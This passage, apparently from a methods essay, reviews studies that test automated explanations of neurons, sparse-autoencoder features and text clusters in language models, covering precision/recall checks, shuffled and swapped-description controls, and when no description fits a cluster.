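The best-documented case of high scores followed by poor results involves single neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues rechecked GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 explanations from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 (Feldhus and Kopf give a lower count).

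They tested each explanation for two kinds of error. To find texts that fitted the explanation but didn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each one in a sentence. To find texts that activated the neuron but didn't fit the explanation, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them.

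On average, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. A neuron that GPT-4 had linked to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another, linked to colours, responded to pink but not to magenta. Across these 300 explanations, the correlation between the original score and the new F1 was only −0.1. The original scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, so a strong correlation was unlikely, but the result does show that explanations scored near 1 were no more trustworthy than those scored near 0.8.

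Huang and colleagues also work out how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. The original test used only ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share s of all excerpts does, the probability is

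1 − (1 − s)⁵ ≈ 5s.

If "2001" appeared in one excerpt out of 1,000, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time, even though half of what the explanation covers is wrong. Huang and colleagues catch the error because they draw their test sentences from what the explanation covers, so about half of them contain "2001". For the cooking rule, this would mean collecting varied texts about cooking and checking how many lie inside the cluster.

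Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect what GPT-2 XL writes. In one example, the model is given "The year after 2023 is" while the researchers replace a neuron's value with the value it had for the same sentence about 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, changing neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as changing random ones. Changing neurons described as responding to numbers had somewhat more effect, but still far less than changing neurons chosen by how closely their activity tracked the relevant tokens. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer in the expected way.

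### New texts sent back through the model

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) tests descriptions on newly written texts, as *SAEExplainer* does. Its method explains each neuron by describing clusters of texts. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations and divides them into five clusters by their sentence vectors. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most.

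This method scores a description by generating texts that fit it and running them through the model with ordinary control texts. The AUC is the chance that a generated text activates the neuron more strongly than a control text does. No checker has to decide whether the description fits a text, which removes one source of error.

Testing a description on generated texts can bias the result, because the language model may not write every kind of text the description covers. Suppose a cluster contains recipes but not food essays, and its description is "texts about cooking". A language model asked for texts about cooking may well produce mostly recipes, which would fit the cluster and make the wrong description look right. Food essays would reveal the error. The researcher therefore needs to request as many kinds of text as the description allows.

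### What a wrong description scores

Kopf and colleagues ran two controls to test how well their method scores when a description is unrelated to the neuron. In the first, they gave each neuron descriptions written for other neurons. In the second, they filled the clusters with random sentences and had the describer label those. The table gives the AUC for neurons in GPT-2 XL, with 95% confidence intervals.

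| Version | Best of five descriptions | Average of five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Real descriptions | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
| Shuffled clusters | 0.68 (0.59–0.76) | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) |
| Swapped descriptions | 0.65 (0.56–0.74) | 0.52 (0.48–0.57) |

The real descriptions clearly did better, which is good evidence that they contain information about their own neurons. Kopf and colleagues call the control scores almost random, which is true of the averages. But when they kept only the best of five descriptions, even swapped ones reached 0.65, because the highest of several chance results is usually above average. A researcher who picks the best of 60 proposals should also pick the best of 60 in the control.

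A second measure, based on average activation, also fell in both controls, but it varied so much between neurons that most of the differences were not significant.

Huang and colleagues also show how a control changes the meaning of a score. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from several neurons at once whether a text fits an explanation. One version used neurons with similar explanations, and the control used random neurons. The table gives F1 scores.

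| Neurons | Matching explanations | Random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1, with probe | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2, with probe | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4, with probe | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16, with probe | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The score in the first column rises steadily while the advantage over random neurons almost disappears. The probe can recover the answer from nearly any 16 neurons in the layer, so an F1 of 0.73 is very little evidence that the explanations are faithful.

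In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description for each of 100 features per autoencoder. In a test called fuzzing, it then judged whether highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes such questions as simple enough for human checkers too.

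In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in smaller models the random versions scored lower. A further control gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Scores then fell close to chance, so the test was working.

These descriptions may still have been faithful. A network with random weights represents the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "bank" and a describer can name it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. They argue that a good average score does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, but they do not claim that the autoencoders learned nothing from trained models.

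*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for partly random autoencoders, which had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### From single features to clusters

Most of these studies tested neurons or autoencoder features, not clusters. A cluster groups whole vectors and may be more coherent than a neuron, so figures such as the precision of 0.64 for neurons do not apply directly to cluster descriptions.

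The methods transfer better to clusters. Applied to a cluster, the two-way test by Huang and colleagues checks whether the items that fit the description are in the cluster and whether the items in the cluster fit the description. There is no need to decide how strong a neuron's response must be to count.

A researcher who runs new texts through the model needs a rule for assigning them to clusters. K-means has one, but the step-by-step merging that Dalvi and colleagues used on BERT does not, so the researcher would have to add one, such as choosing the cluster with the nearest average vector. If the clusters consist of tokens, the researcher also has to record which token in each new text is supposed to fit the description.

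Both kinds of control are easy to adapt. Swapping descriptions between clusters requires only extra scoring. Shuffling the texts among clusters also requires new descriptions, but it shows what the describer writes for random groups. To adapt the control by Heap and colleagues, a researcher would cluster vectors from a copy of the model with random weights. If those clusters get equally good descriptions, the original descriptions may be faithful but reveal little beyond which words the texts share.

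The experiments that changed neurons have no direct equivalent for clusters, because a cluster is not a part of the model that can be changed. Those experiments also address a different question, which is whether the model uses a property to choose its next word. A description can be true of a cluster's members and false of all other texts even if the model never uses the property this way.

### When a strict test fails a good description

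A low score on a strict test can have causes other than a bad description, such as errors by the checker. If the checker judges each of four conditions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept only about 66% of the texts that meet all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Vague wording causes a related problem. Huang and colleagues examined one explanation that read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations in that dataset contain the phrase "related to". The researchers removed ambiguous test sentences, and when they read the generated sentences, they found over 95% valid. Bad test sentences are therefore unlikely to have caused the low scores they reported, but removing the ambiguous ones also means that explanations don't lose points for being vague.

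Near misses may also be mislabelled. In the invented example, suppose an automatic search for similar texts returns 100 negatives, 20 of which give step-by-step instructions but lie just outside the boundary. The correct rule is then true of about 22 of the 100 negatives, and its validity falls from 0.94 to 0.75. This is slightly below the cooking rule's score against random texts, so comparing scores from different tests could lead a researcher to choose the wrong rule.

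The boundary between two clusters may be arbitrary. If a text lies almost halfway between two K-means centres, a different random start can move it from one cluster to the other. K-means can also split a natural group. If half of the instruction texts end up in a neighbouring cluster, "gives step-by-step instructions" is true of both halves, and no sensible description will separate them.

A researcher can investigate these causes by reading the texts where a description fails. If texts outside the cluster match the description and look just like members, the cluster boundary is probably the problem. Repeating the clustering from several starting points and removing texts that change clusters would give a fairer set of near misses. But removing all the hard texts would make the test lenient again, and unfaithful descriptions could pass.

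It also helps to test the cluster without any description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that the usual scores don't separate how interpretable a feature is from how well a model wrote and tested its explanation. A researcher could show a checker ten texts from the cluster and ten from outside it, then ask which group a new text belongs to. If the checker succeeds with the examples but fails with the description, the description is probably at fault. If it fails with both, the cluster may have no property that the checker can recognise.

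### When no description is the right answer

Even when the same texts end up together again and again, they may have nothing nameable in common.

Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, looked for groups of this kind in grammar. They collected 100 English sentences for each of five constructions, such as the passive. Linguists judged all 100 passives to be examples of the same construction. Dunn and Eida then made up names for constructions that do not exist, such as "Pristine Exemplar". They gave GPT-4 one of these names, an example sentence and six more sentences of the same type, and asked it to pick out the three that were instances of the construction. It almost always picked three.

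They repeated this with 100 example sentences for each name and sentence type. If GPT-4 had been choosing according to the invented name or the example, its groupings should have changed with them. Instead, whatever the name, it was consistent between 90% and 95% of the time about whether to put two sentences in the same group or in different ones. Dunn and Eida point out that a linguist who had proposed one of these constructions would have taken the result as confirmation.

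The 90% to 95% should be compared with the score expected by chance, which is higher than 50%. If each prompt draws six sentences at random from 100, most pairs appear together only a few times. A pair that appeared together twice would average 76% even if GPT-4 picked sentences at random, and a pair that appeared together once could not be inconsistent. A second result is harder to explain by chance. Dunn and Eida used K-means to divide each type of sentence into two groups according to which ones GPT-4 had selected together. Between 71% and 81% of sentences had been selected only with others from their own group, although each appeared in about 30 prompts per combination of name and example set.

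They then compared the groups and found no difference in construction. One group of passives included "All tropical cyclones are driven by high heat content waters", and the other included a sentence about pressure for change being "driven by the wish of women". A second experiment used the vectors that models assign to sentences, and it also separated sentences that linguists regard as the same construction.

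Dunn and Eida describe the groups as hallucinated constructions but acknowledge that the linguists could be mistaken instead. The linguists were looking for differences in grammar, so the groups might still differ in something else, such as length, topic or how typical a sentence sounds. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against grammatical descriptions of the groups than against other kinds of description.

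A describer that had to name the difference between the two groups of passives would probably produce something fluent. GPT-4 came close to doing this in one of the rare cases where it found no match and explained why. It said the example had a possessive pronoun as the subject of a subordinate clause after a verb of cognition, among other conditions. Dunn and Eida call this description partly nonsensical and mostly far too specific.

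A prompt for describing clusters should therefore allow the answer "no common property". The researcher can test whether the describer uses this answer properly by including shuffled clusters, for which it is right, and clusters with a known property, for which it is wrong. The researcher has the strongest grounds for leaving a real cluster undescribed when proposals from several models and people all score about as low as the shuffled controls, and checkers given examples from the cluster can't tell which new texts belong to it. Even then, "no description found" is a safer report than "no description exists", because someone may later think of a property that fits.
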